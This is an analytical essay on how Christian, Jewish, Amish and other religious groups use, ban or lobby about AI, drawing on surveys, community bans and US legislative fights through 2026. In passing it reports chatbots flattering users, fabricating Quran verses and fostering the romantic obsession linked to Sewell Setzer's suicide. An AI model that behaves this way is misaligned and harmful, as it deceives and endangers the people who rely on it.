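Barna, a Christian research firm, and Gloo surveyed 442 Protestant pastors online in December 2025, with quotas for church size, denomination and region. According to Barna's *New Research*, only 13 percent said they did not use AI at all. Half used it for brainstorming, 37 percent for graphic design and 36 percent to research biblical or theological topics.

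Twenty-four percent of pastors used AI to write or edit sermons. In early 2024, 12 percent said they were comfortable doing so. Barna describes this as a near doubling, but the two figures do not show how fast the practice has grown, because pastors can use AI this way without being comfortable with it.

The pastors were less enthusiastic about AI than churchgoers were. The table's figures on worry come from Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, which covers the same two surveys.

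| Attitude to AI | Pastors | Practising Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 71% | 36% |
| Conflicted | 40% | 18% |
| Hopeful | 18% | 34% |
| Excited | 10% | 32% |
| Worried that it misinterprets Scripture | 94% | 83% |
| Worried that it will replace pastors | 63% | 72% |

Since 87 percent of the pastors used AI and 94 percent of the same pastors worried that it misreads Scripture, at least 81 percent must have done both. Thirteen percent did not use it and 6 percent did not worry. Even if no pastor belonged to both of these groups, together they would make up only 19 percent, which leaves 81. As a formula, the smallest possible overlap is

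0.87 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.81.

As many as 87 percent of pastors may have both used AI and worried about it, if every pastor who used it also worried. At least 18 percent of pastors, or three quarters of those who used AI to write or edit sermons, must have done so while worrying that it misreads Scripture.

The 87 percent may be too high, because an online survey may attract pastors who are comfortable with technology. Lifeway's telephone survey three months earlier found only 42 percent using AI for ministry. The questions also differed, and a pastor who makes a poster with an image generator might not count that as using AI for ministry. If Lifeway's figure is closer to the truth, the minimum overlap falls to 36 percent, still a large share of the clergy.

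### Is the worry an objection?

Barna's question about Scripture measures worry about mistakes, and people can have that worry and still use AI. A pastor who expects mistakes may check what the chatbot tells him, just as someone who worries about road accidents may drive to work carefully. His worry would count as an objection only if he thought people should not use AI. The worry is not especially religious either, since 74 percent of all American adults shared it.

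One test would be whether pastors who worry use AI less than pastors who don't. Barna's sample of 442 pastors includes only about 27 (6 percent) without the worry, too few for a reliable comparison. Because the other 94 percent share the worry, it explains little about why they behave differently.

Seventy-nine percent of pastors had a more theological fear, that AI might come to replace God. At least 66 percent must therefore have had this fear and used AI. They were not necessarily inconsistent. A pastor who asks a chatbot for discussion questions is unlikely to worship it, and may be worried instead about a lonely parishioner who consults one every night. Barna also found some support for that fear. According to Christianity Daily, 34 percent of practising Christians agreed that spiritual advice from AI is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Since 83 percent worried about AI misreading Scripture,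 at least 17 percent held both views. These are harder to reconcile than the pastors' fear and their use of AI, because both concern how reliable AI is on religion.

Interviews in Britain show how experts can use a tool that they would not trust others to use. For *Resilience, Religion and Robots*, Fenton and Shannahan (2026) interviewed 28 religious leaders from six faiths for about an hour each, including a Catholic bishop, Sikh and Hindu priests and tutors at Islamic colleges. A Muslim academic said that years of training made it possible to notice when a chatbot was badly wrong. Another Muslim leader complained that members of his congregation repeated things from ChatGPT without checking them, and had heard of it inventing verses of the Quran. Similarly, the researchers could correct their transcription software when it wrote "chronic" for "Quranic" and "seek" for "Sikh" because they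 knew what the speakers meant.

The religious leaders Fenton and Shannahan interviewed broadly accepted AI for minutes, letters and graphic design. Fewer had used it for sermons and prayers, and some thought preparing worship should remain human work. Almost all distrusted the large technology companies. A Quaker said that if social media was like cocaine, AI could be like crack. Fenton and Shannahan mostly interviewed people who already knew something about AI and concentrated on its present uses, so the interviews provide little evidence about ordinary clergy or about attitudes to superintelligence.

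The interviewers also learned that the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, a central Sikh governing body, has issued a worldwide ban on using generative AI to depict Sikh gurus or sacred texts. A Sikh could obey the ban and still use ChatGPT for other purposes.

Latter-day Saint guidance also restricts particular uses. Gerrit W. Gong, one of the church's twelve apostles, told Deseret News that the church advises leaders against using AI to write talks or generate images, especially of God. He said AI "cannot replace revelation", but he would like it to help with tracing the family tree of everyone who has ever lived and with translation, as the church works in 125 languages. The church is also developing its own test of how fairly AI models portray religious belief, which implies that it expects its members and others to keep using them.

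### Haredi bans on AI

Some Haredi rabbis object to AI use itself. The Forward's *There is no Hasidic ban on tech* reported that in 2023 more than a dozen rabbis of Skver, a small Hasidic group, told its members to avoid all artificial intelligence. Hasidic Jews are Haredim who follow a dynasty of rabbis. Leaders of the Satmar and Bobov dynasties soon made similar appeals, according to Rockland Daily's *Prominent Admorim and Rabbonim Join Call to Ban AI Technology*. In June 2023, Sapir reports, 25 well-known Haredi rabbis jointly banned chatbots.

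A second wave began on 4 January 2026, when the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas (Talmudic schools) met in Lakewood, New Jersey. Many Haredim carry "kosher" phones, which have no browser or only a filtered one. The rabbis had discovered that people could call or text a chatbot from these phones. They agreed to hold a day of fasting and prayer and to promote phones that block AI.

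The following month the Gur dynasty forbade any dialogue with an AI system, even for work, in a letter quoted in Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026). The dynasty called AI "the evil inclination of our generation" and described it as more dangerous than the unfiltered internet. In May the Satmar Rebbe told his followers in an emergency broadcast to keep away from any device that gives access to AI, including kosher phones. He said boys, girls and married students were "descending directly into hell", according to Israel National News.

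The rabbis' objections to AI go beyond the fear of pornography and heresy that led them to restrict the internet. Keene reports in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* that the rabbis at Lakewood were most concerned about what chatbots do to relationships. They worried that a man who gets used to a machine that says what he wants to hear may find it harder to live with a wife who doesn't. They also appealed to *ameilut*, the toil of studying the Torah. In their view, the effort of finding a question and an answer is itself holy, so a man who has AI write his Sabbath commentary misses the point of studying.

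The objection that AI spares students effort is much harder for AI companies to remove than the pastors' worry about mistakes, since a perfect chatbot would spare students even more. Binyamin Chuta, a Haredi rabbi in Israel, makes a similar point about legal rulings. He told Spiriton (2026), in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend*, that a chatbot lists every opinion, so people will choose the easiest. He said that even a chatbot that never made a mistake would be a rabbi who permits everything.

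### How a community enforces a ban

Rabbis can enforce a ban most easily when someone other than the user controls the equipment. In Israel, a rabbinic committee blocks forbidden numbers on kosher phone lines, but the United States has no such mechanism, according to Israel National News. That helps explain why the chatbot phone lines alarmed the rabbis of Lakewood in particular. American groups have since tried to introduce similar controls. By late February, *AI Chatbots* (2026), Let's Talk Tech's guidance for Haredi teachers, was directing readers to a list of phones with AI blocked.

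Filtering companies control what people can see on computers and smartphones. They used to allow a short list of websites and block the rest. A chatbot is harder to filter because it can produce text on any subject within one permitted page, so at least one Israeli company adds its own instructions to the AI system about which subjects to avoid.

Schools give the rules much of their force. At Lakewood the rabbis told the heads of boys' and girls' schools to speak about AI on the fast day and to set firm boundaries to eliminate its use, The Yeshiva World reports. Many Haredi schools already require parents to filter their phones. A family that refuses may struggle to get its children admitted, and other families may hesitate to marry into it. These sanctions work without police or courts because the people who impose them control things every Haredi family needs.

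Obeying religious limits on technology can put people in danger. Hundreds of thousands of Haredim in Israel do not receive early warnings of Iranian missiles because their basic phones cannot display them, according to JNS's *Ultra-Orthodox using basic cell phones miss missiles alerts*. They carry these phones to avoid the internet, and most did so before ChatGPT was released, so they did not give up the warnings to avoid AI. Their choice still shows how much some communities will give up to keep a technology out. Haredi families in Israel are also poorer on average than other Israeli Jews, which counts against the idea that only the rich can afford to refuse a technology.

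### Where enforcement fails

Spiriton's team at Shomrim, an Israeli news organisation, tested a filter at a public computer centre in Bnei Brak, a largely Haredi city, and got round it within a few minutes. When they wrote to a chatbot as a yeshiva student attracted to men, they received a warning about conversion therapy and the contact details of support groups. When they wrote as a student unsure about military service, which most Haredi rabbis oppose, the chatbot encouraged them to enlist.

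Work makes it even harder for the rabbis to keep people from using AI. A 32-year-old Haredi man told Spiriton that strict filters make AI so inefficient that several of his friends have uninstalled the filters. The filtering companies' attempt to block AI thus weakened the older campaign against the internet. Chuta's own daughters, a graphic designer and an accountant, use AI tools regularly. Even Gur's rabbis made an exception for limited, filtered use of tools that produce technical output without free conversation.

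AI also appears in products that rabbis have already approved. In Brooklyn, a man asked Baruch Kahana to remove the AI assistant from WhatsApp on his phone, a request Kahana had never had in ten years of making devices kosher. NEWSru.co.il, citing The Times of Israel, reports that the founder of Kahana's organisation, the Technology Awareness Group, admits that it cannot yet control such technology effectively.

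Some members of religious communities look for a permitted version of AI instead. Within days of the Skver ban in 2023, a Chabad Hasid built Kosher.Chat, a filtered chatbot that used OpenAI's technology and was officially limited to questions outside the Torah, according to Pardes' *Hasidic approaches to AI* (2025).

Nobody has reliably measured how many Haredim obey rabbis who object to AI. In an informal 2025 survey, Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University found that 94 percent of her ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and that two thirds asked it about Jewish law. The true share is probably lower, because Haredim who avoid the internet are unlikely to answer many informal surveys. The evidence about internet use is better. In a telephone survey of 795 Israeli Haredim, about 80 percent used the internet despite years of rabbinic opposition, according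 to the Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022).

Satmar's leaders told their followers to stay away from AI in 2023, but the Satmar Rebbe made an emergency broadcast three years later, which suggests that not all of them had listened. In 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet, but the rabbis soon gave up on a total ban and settled for filters. The Yeshiva World's *Second Lakewood Asifa Addresses Growing Concerns Over AI With Local Roshei Yeshiva* reports that rabbis in Lakewood had still not set a date for the fast at their second meeting on AI, four days after the first.

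No central body could have banned AI for all Haredim. Byron (2026), in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, notes that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood rabbis and argued that AI has kosher uses. One reader of The Yeshiva World doubted that the heads of the yeshivas would now turn down donations from businesses that use AI.

### The Amish

Each of the roughly 2,600 Amish churches in the United States decides which technologies its members may use under its own rules, the *Ordnung*, according to QOSHE's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a repost of a New York magazine article. Amish leaders told the media researcher Ems that they worried new technology might weaken people's sense of purpose (*How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*), but they allow some devices that suit their aims. Allen Hoover, a businessman from a related community in Pennsylvania,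 has supplied text-based computers to farms and workshops for 21 years. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the work "has not made me a popular person" (*This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish*, 2026).

Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* points out that neighbours would notice an Amish family's car but may never see a smartphone in someone's pocket. Someone who keeps breaking the rules can eventually be excommunicated and shunned, but only if the church finds out.

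A chatbot is even easier to hide, because it needs no new device. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old Amish man in Holmes County, Ohio, belongs to a church that bans smartphones. When his employer asked him to research an excavating machine, he used his flip phone to call 1-800-CHATGPT, which lets callers talk to OpenAI's chatbot. He was open about it and recommended the service to the reporter, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*. The rabbis of Lakewood called for a fast because of the same loophole.

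In the same family, Daniel Wengerd had a chatbot help him write a Valentine to his wife, who noticed at once that it didn't sound like him. He is also a minister and helped his church decide to ban smartphones and social media and to allow e-bikes, solar power and filtered internet access. His church seems to have no rule against using AI.

Few Amish people have joined him. Marcus Yoder, who works at an Amish and Mennonite heritage centre in Holmes County, estimates that fewer than half of the Amish there have access to the web and that fewer than 10 percent of those have tried generative AI. If both guesses are right, fewer than 5 percent of the settlement's roughly 40,000 people, or at most about 2,000, have used it online. That figure excludes anyone who, like Lewis, uses AI only by telephone. Older rules about computers and phones, rather than a decision to reject AI, keep most of the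 others from using it.

### Why some refuse and others do not

Convenience explains much of the behaviour within each group. Pastors use AI most for brainstorming, Haredi accountants use it at work, and the Amish who have tried it tend to run businesses. But convenience does not explain the differences between groups, because a chatbot would save a Gur Hasid as much time as it saves a Methodist minister.

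The specific objection better explains who refuses AI and who keeps using it. Someone who objects to AI leading worship, or to anyone building superintelligence, has no reason to stop using AI to write letters. *ChatGPT and the Shulchan Aruch* (Amar, 2026) reports that Aharon Harel, an Israeli rabbi, uses AI almost daily but warns against treating it as an authority on Jewish law. The Lakewood rabbis object to conversing with a machine, so anyone who agrees with them has to stop doing so. Most of the pastors in Barna's survey have probably never held a view that would require them to give up AI.

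Religions that seek converts also have a reason to use every medium that reaches people. Sanders thought Magisterium AI could be "the greatest instrument of evangelization in history", and Chabad, the most outward-looking of the Hasidic movements, asked for its own chatbot while others were banning them. The Amish and most other Haredim do not seek converts, so they lose less by avoiding AI.

A lack of guidance from clergy is a weaker explanation, although churches do provide little. About a third of practising Christians would welcome teaching from their pastor on new technology, but only 12 percent of pastors feel comfortable giving it. In a separate survey of church leaders, 64 percent thought it important for churches to have a policy on AI, but only 5 percent said their church had one. More teaching might change what Christians use AI for, but it probably wouldn't persuade many to give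 it up, because clergy use it too. Haredim have had very clear guidance since 2023, and many use AI regardless.

Once a community objects to using AI, its power to enforce a rule seems to matter most. Israeli rabbis can block a phone number and a school can turn a family away, while a Baptist pastor who banned ChatGPT could not check whether members obeyed and might lose some of them to another church. Even the communities with the most power to enforce rules are losing some of it as companies build AI into messaging and office software, because it is much harder to ban a feature of a program that members need for work than a device they can do without.

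This explanation rests on only a few communities, and they differ from mainstream churches in many other ways. Better evidence would come from comparing Hasidic groups that live in the same neighbourhoods and do similar jobs but have different rules, such as Skver and Chabad. If Skver's members used AI almost as much as Chabad's, the bans would be having little effect.

Fear of catastrophe alone does not seem to make people refuse AI. The Haredi man who spoke to Spiriton described a recent meeting in his community, one of the most hostile to technology in Israel. A rabbi at the meeting said AI would destroy the world, but that it was already here and everyone was using it. Those present went on to discuss how much internet access to allow.

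## From statements to organised pressure

A believer who gives up chatbots does almost nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. Laws might stop the company, and pressure from shareholders or protesters might slow it. Since the spring of 2025, American religious groups have written to Congress, visited lawmakers and helped to draft a bill. They have mostly asked for protection for children and for states' right to regulate AI.

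### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill, that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Some 43 states had enacted 131 AI regulations since 2016, according to Stanford figures in The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The bill would have overridden state laws without replacing them with federal rules, an extreme form of pre-emption.

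Religious groups objected the following month. In a letter dated 23 June, the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025), an interfaith group, asked Congress to drop the moratorium. The signers, who included the imam Abdullah Antepli, compared AI to fire and wanted "neither to halt progress nor unleash chaos". The National Association of Evangelicals joined the appeal and was particularly concerned that the package tied broadband funding to the moratorium (*Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

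In November, Republican leaders tried again, hoping to attach pre-emption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. On 24 November, 43 faith leaders wrote to the leaders of both parties to oppose the plan. The signatories included nearly 20 rabbis, a founder of a conservative Christian legal group, members of the Buddhism & AI Initiative and Mormon Women for Ethical Government, and Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals. They wanted a strong federal framework that would protect children and workers and leave states free to do more. They repeated that they did not want to halt progress.

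The evangelical signatories risked some goodwill with President Trump, who supported the measure, but none of the signatories had to spend much money or give anything up.

Eight days later the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for pre-emption. He added his colleagues were still looking for other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

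On 11 December Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists two further attempts to override state laws: a White House legislative framework in March 2026 and a proposed policy statement from the Federal Trade Commission in July. None of the three is a statute, and critics argue that the president and the commission have no power to override state law on their own.

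Faith leaders had helped to defend states' right to regulate AI, but they could not make states use it, and the states' response was mixed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning. But Colorado, which had passed one of the broadest state laws, replaced it in May with a version that a privacy group says lacks many important safety and testing requirements. It did so while facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department, before any court had ruled.

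Pre-emption was back in Congress by June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). They later sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, hire outside auditors or report incidents. In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. This is close to what the 43 leaders had wanted, but Democrats had just won the House, which explains the change more simply than a year-old letter does.

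### Children and chatbots

Also in November 2025, another coalition, which included the National Association of Evangelicals, asked House members to restrict AI chatbots. *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* (Chow, 2025) connects Christian concern about chatbots with cases like that of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024 after becoming romantically obsessed with a chatbot. Father Michael Baggot, a professor in Rome who advises the Catholic chatbot Magisterium AI, has counselled Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia.

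At about the same time, a House committee announced that it would consider 19 bills on children's online safety. The coalition's letter may have encouraged the committee, but 19 bills take months to prepare, so most of the work must have been done before the letter.

The best evidence of religious influence on a particular text comes from Chow, who reports that a working group formed by the Faith Family Technology Network shaped the final wording of Senator Josh Hawley's bill on AI companions. The network is a weekly meeting of policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders that Michael Toscano, a Catholic at the Institute for Family Studies, helps to run. Its members also wrote letters against pre-emption and talked privately with the team behind Steve Bannon's podcast *War Room*, which many of Trump's supporters follow.

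This took the network's members months of work, far more than a signature would have, and gave them a say in the details of a bill. But Hawley had been attacking technology companies for years before he met them, and he would probably have introduced some bill anyway. Secular pressure was also strong. A senator of any religion would find it hard to refuse families who say that chatbots harmed their children, and in April 2026 such families wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees and accused the companies of putting profit first (Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026)).

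The US Catholic bishops have lobbied for longer and in more detail than most religious groups. They sent Congress policy recommendations on AI in June 2025. In March 2026 their conference (USCCB, 2026) wrote to the House about the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to do more to protect minors. The bishops welcomed the House committee's work but objected that the House version left out key provisions. To write the letter, their staff had to compare versions of the bill, as professional lobbyists ordinarily do.

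Eight days after Pope Leo presented his encyclical on 25 May, the Jesuits of Canada and the United States wrote to congressional leaders about what it meant for AI policy, according to *Jesuits to Congress* (Desciak, 2026). *In AI guardrails push, US bishops advocate for Kids Online Safety Act* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that more than a dozen bishops met members of Congress at the Capitol on 16 September to ask for AI guardrails and for the Kids Online Safety Act. The bishops' conference announced a task force on AI the same day.

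The visit took little extra effort. Archbishop Alexander Sample of Portland told Scanlon that the bishops were already in Washington for a committee meeting and "just took the opportunity". The timing was poor, because lawmakers were about to leave town and did not plan to return until after the November elections. The task force is a bigger commitment, since it will need staff and bishops' time for as long as it lasts.

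Six days after the visit, Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". He wanted to rename it "superintelligence".

Evangelicals have also lobbied against sexual deepfakes, realistic AI-made sexual images of real people. The National Association of Evangelicals and other members of a coalition called Word & Wisdom urged Congress to pass the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously in January 2026, days after users of Musk's chatbot Grok flooded the social network X with sexualised pictures of women. The scandal probably influenced senators more than the coalition's lobbying did.

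### The statement against AI personhood

In December 2026 the Faith Family Technology Network addressed a question Leo had raised in October, whether the law should ever treat an AI system as a person, in a statement called "Against Personhood for AI". The network had published it by 7 December, the date of a report on the statement cited in InfoVaticana's *Cordileone, Golka y otros líderes católicos de EE. UU. firman una carta* (2026).

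InfoVaticana counted nearly 150 signatories to the statement against AI personhood, The Christian Post's *Faith leaders oppose proposals to grant AI 'personhood'* (2026) more than 100, and WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) more than 200. People may have kept signing during the week, which could explain the different counts. The signatories included the archbishops of San Francisco and Denver, Kim, the directors of several state Catholic conferences, and senior staff at Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Fifteen were Catholic bishops, according to Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI*.

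The signers call AI personhood "a category error" because AI systems are artefacts, not living beings. They fear that it would let AI companies escape responsibility for their products and would make romances with machines seem normal. They also argue that anyone who equates intelligence with personhood will end up treating people with mental disabilities as less than human. Leo's encyclical and *Antiqua et Nova* express the same concern.

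They name Argentina and Delaware as places considering proposals. Delaware matters because so many American companies incorporate there. A committee of its legislature has drafted a bill to test companies run by AI, and lawmakers may introduce it in 2027. A human or an ordinary company would own such a business and appoint an AI agent to manage it. The draft would widen the legal definition of "person" to include that agent.

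Supporters of the draft could reply that it gives an AI system a job without giving it rights. A company is already a legal person, yet it cannot marry or vote. The signers' argument about responsibility answers this well. A court can punish a human manager who breaks the law, while the owners of a limited liability company usually lose no more than they put in. If an AI agent replaces the manager, there may be nobody to punish. The signers' arguments about romance and disability concern the moral status of machines, which the Delaware draft would not settle.

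People could sign the statement without giving up much. Even employees of AI companies could sign, because their employers can sell chatbots that aren't legal persons. It is too early to say whether the statement has had any effect, since Delaware's lawmakers have not yet introduced the bill.

### Faith-based investors

Religious pension funds and orders of nuns own shares in technology companies, and shareholders can put proposals to a vote at annual meetings. Many of these investors work through the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility. The center grew out of a 1971 campaign in which the Episcopal Church asked General Motors to leave South Africa because of apartheid.

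In an early case on AI, the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood, a Catholic order in New York, used a shareholder proposal in 2019 to ask Amazon to stop selling its facial recognition software to governments unless an independent study found that it did not contribute to human rights violations. Amazon asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates such votes, to let it keep the proposal off the ballot, but the SEC refused. The proposal won about 2 percent of the votes. A milder proposal from a secular investor, which asked only for a study, won about 28 percent.

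The sisters got part of what they wanted a year later, in June 2020, when Amazon stopped selling the software to American police. The decision came during the nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and in the same week as similar announcements from IBM and Microsoft. The sisters had helped to put the subject before Amazon's board, but the protests are a much more likely reason for the decision.

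Members of the Interfaith Center have since asked companies such as Meta and Alphabet to report on how their algorithms affect children and human rights. These proposals rarely win, partly because founders hold shares with extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so everyone else together has 39 percent. If a proposal that he opposes gets 15 percent of all votes, its share of the votes he does not control is

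0.15 / 0.39 ≈ 0.38.

If the other shareholders cast all their votes, well over a third of those votes would then have gone to the proposal. Most such proposals are only advisory, so executives are free to ignore the result, but they may still take notice of that level of support.

Under rules the SEC adopted in 2020, an investor needs to have held only $2,000 of stock for three years to file a shareholder proposal. The main expense is the time of whoever writes the proposal and argues with the company's lawyers. An investor who sells the shares in protest could lose more money and would also give up the vote.

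Faith-based investors do not appear to have asked any company to stop trying to build superintelligence. For most of 2025 and 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, so investors could reach them only through large backers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet. A fund could ask those backers what they would do if a system they had paid for became uncontrollable.

### Data centres and street protests

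Congregations may have more power over data centres than over any other part of the AI industry. A company that wants to build a data centre needs land, electricity and usually permission from a local board. The board's members may attend the same churches as the people who object, and a pastor can fill the room at a zoning meeting by bringing 50 congregants.

Higgins says AI companies are already at odds with many Americans over data centres and over Flock cameras, which record passing cars' licence plates. He sees criticism from the pulpit as a further political risk for them. But churchgoers who are angry about data centres have not necessarily been organised by their churches, and no national denomination appears to have run its own campaign about data centres. There may be much more local activity that is hard to trace, since the only record of a minister speaking against a data centre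 at a county meeting may be the minutes.

Such disputes are also little evidence of what people think of AI. A congregation may worry about noise, water or the price of electricity, and would have no complaint if the company built the same data centre two counties away. Because the company could build elsewhere, one local victory would hardly slow AI development. Many such victories might, even if the protesters knew nothing about superintelligence, because companies need enormous computing power to train their models.

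Secular groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI have organised most of the street protests against AI companies. Individual believers may well have joined them, but no major denomination appears to have called on its members to protest. The closest religious equivalent is the fast day that Haredi rabbis agreed to hold in January 2026, which was meant to change their own followers' behaviour rather than OpenAI's.

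### How much of this concerns superintelligence?

Religious groups made at least 12 appeals to the US government or lawmakers between May 2025 and December 2026. The table sorts them by main subject. It includes the evangelicals' May 2025 letter to Trump. It also includes the US bishops' warning in October 2026 that AI could help governments watch and persecute religious groups, reported in EWTN News' *Ahead of Religious Freedom Day, U.S. bishops call for ethical AI* (2026).

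| Main subject | Appeals | Who made them |
|---|---|---|
| Children's safety | 4 | US bishops (twice), a coalition with the National Association of Evangelicals, the Faith Family Technology Network |
| States' right to regulate AI | 2 | Interfaith coalitions in June and November 2025 |
| AI policy in general | 2 | US bishops, Jesuits |
| Sexual deepfakes | 1 | Word & Wisdom coalition |
| Surveillance and persecution | 1 | US bishops |
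| Legal personhood | 1 | Faith Family Technology Network |
| Uncontrollable AI and the loss of work | 1 | Evangelical leaders writing to Trump |

Only one of the 12 appeals is mainly about machines that nobody can control, and even its signers asked for an advisory council rather than a ban. The same row also covers jobs, and the letters on state laws mention workers too. None of the appeals is about local harm, and none is mainly about war, although Leo is severe on that subject.

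The sorting is rough because the bishops' September visit covered AI guardrails as well as child safety. The list also leaves out lobbying in state capitals, where Catholic conferences have permanent offices. But moving two or three items to other rows would not change the result much.

Child safety is an easier cause for a religious lobbyist than the danger of superintelligence. The victims are identifiable children with parents, bills already exist, and both parties say they want to protect children. It makes sense for an office with a few staff members to spend its time on a bill that might pass this year. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone within a decade should work on that risk instead, but most of these lobbyists have never said they believe this.

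Action on child safety might still help protect against superintelligence. If Congress made companies test chatbots before selling them to teenagers, it would have to provide for inspectors and legal powers that it could later use on more dangerous systems. Some state laws also cover catastrophic risks, and the pre-emption measures of 2025 would have blocked those laws along with the rest. The faith leaders who defended state laws therefore defended some protection against superintelligence, whether or not they meant to.

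A better test came in September 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Johnnie Moore, Walter Kim and Paolo Benanti had all signed a statement calling for the kind of ban the bill proposed. No major religious body appears to have endorsed the bill, and it has not become law.

Religious leaders have respectable reasons not to back the bill. It would also pause advanced AI development more generally, which goes beyond the statement and conflicts with Moore's wish for rapid progress in medicine. A Catholic bishop might consider any particular bill a matter for lawmakers. Politics is probably part of the reason too, because Sanders is a democratic socialist, and evangelical leaders who publicly supported him would annoy many of their own members as well as the president. They could avoid this problem by asking a Republican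 to sponsor a narrower bill, but religious leaders do not seem to have done that either.

Some Catholics did support a slowdown that month. *Experts* (Christian, 2026) quotes Matthew Harvey Sanders, who runs Magisterium AI, as calling the industry's own warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, an ethicist who belongs to a Vatican working group on AI, said that the people closest to the technology deserve to be heard. By then nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the government to support an international effort to pace development, far more than the number of clergy who had signed any of the letters to Congress.

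### Do faith leaders sway lawmakers?

Chris MacKenzie, of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Chow that some members of Congress, especially on the right, "are really guided by their faith", so faith leaders have a real impact on them. MacKenzie has an interest in saying this, because his group works with faith leaders and wants the same laws. But the claim is plausible, especially given the numbers in the Senate in 2025.

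Republicans then held 53 of the 100 Senate seats. The budget package needed only a simple majority, and the Democrats were united against the moratorium, so four Republican rebels were enough to defeat the moratorium. The Markup likewise attributes the result to a small rebellion within a slim majority. MacKenzie therefore needs to show only that clergy influenced four Republicans, not the whole Senate.

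The 99 to 1 vote cannot show whether they did, because the moratorium had already lost by the time senators voted. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it. The decisive moment came the night before, when Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew from a compromise she had reached with him. She wanted to protect children online and Nashville's musicians, whose voices AI can copy. Blackburn is a Christian conservative and may have listened to pastors, but she had worked on child safety for years and had many musicians among her voters.

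The defence bill is weaker evidence of religious influence. It needed 60 votes in the Senate, so the 47 Democrats could have blocked it on their own. They might have been unwilling to delay soldiers' pay over AI, in which case Republican doubts still mattered. But Neenan (2025) reports that several Republican lawmakers and governors were also fiercely opposed, and governors have an obvious reason, unrelated to religion, to dislike losing power to Washington.

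Many others were writing to Congress that month:

- More than 250 organisations, including unions, parents' groups and environmentalists, signed a letter described in Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025).
- More than 290 state lawmakers signed another, according to MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*.
- The attorneys general of 36 states and territories sent a third, a day after the faith leaders, as National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) records.

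The public agreed with them. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a poll by the Institute for Family Studies found three-to-one opposition to putting pre-emption in the defence bill. Doris Matsui, a Democratic congresswoman, cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults, including 79 percent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security (Matsui (2025)). A Republican who voted against pre-emption was doing what most of his voters wanted and did not need religious leaders to persuade him.

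Those who took part credit several groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA* quotes the group's president thanking parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, workers and voters. Intercessors for America, a Christian prayer network that might be expected to credit believers, attributes the 99 to 1 vote largely to child safety advocates. Many of those advocates are surely Christians, but they were speaking as parents or experts.

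Clearer proof would be a lawmaker who said that meeting clergy had changed their position. The 2009 House health bill is an example of strong religious influence. That November, the Catholic bishops insisted that the bill must not pay for abortions. Bart Stupak, an anti-abortion Democrat, had enough allies to defeat the bill, so the leadership allowed a vote on his amendment, which passed by 240 to 194. On AI, religious groups have not had both a precise demand and a group of lawmakers prepared to defeat a major bill over it.

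It is also easier to stop a measure than to pass one. Opponents of pre-emption won if Congress did nothing. The bishops' other requests need majorities in both chambers and usually the president's signature. A prohibition on superintelligence would need the same approval and would be much more disruptive. The defeat of pre-emption is therefore reasonable evidence that faith leaders can strengthen a popular coalition trying to block a measure, but very poor evidence that they could get a ban passed.

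### A movement or a series of letters?

Higgins wrote in October 2026 that the Christian community "appears poised to put its stamp on AI early". One person he spoke to said churches are good at giving people a way to advocate. A church already has a building, a weekly audience and a leader whom many members trust, while a new secular group would have to acquire all three.

Chow found similar signs a year earlier. Michael Grayston, a pastor in Austin, had led a discussion at his church about teenagers who confide in chatbots instead of friends. Nina Lutz, a doctoral student who interviewed 40 faith leaders, heard many complaints about the rush to develop AI. Brad Littlejohn, who runs the Faith Family Technology Network with Toscano, said that more and more conservative Christians realise they disagree with the administration about AI.

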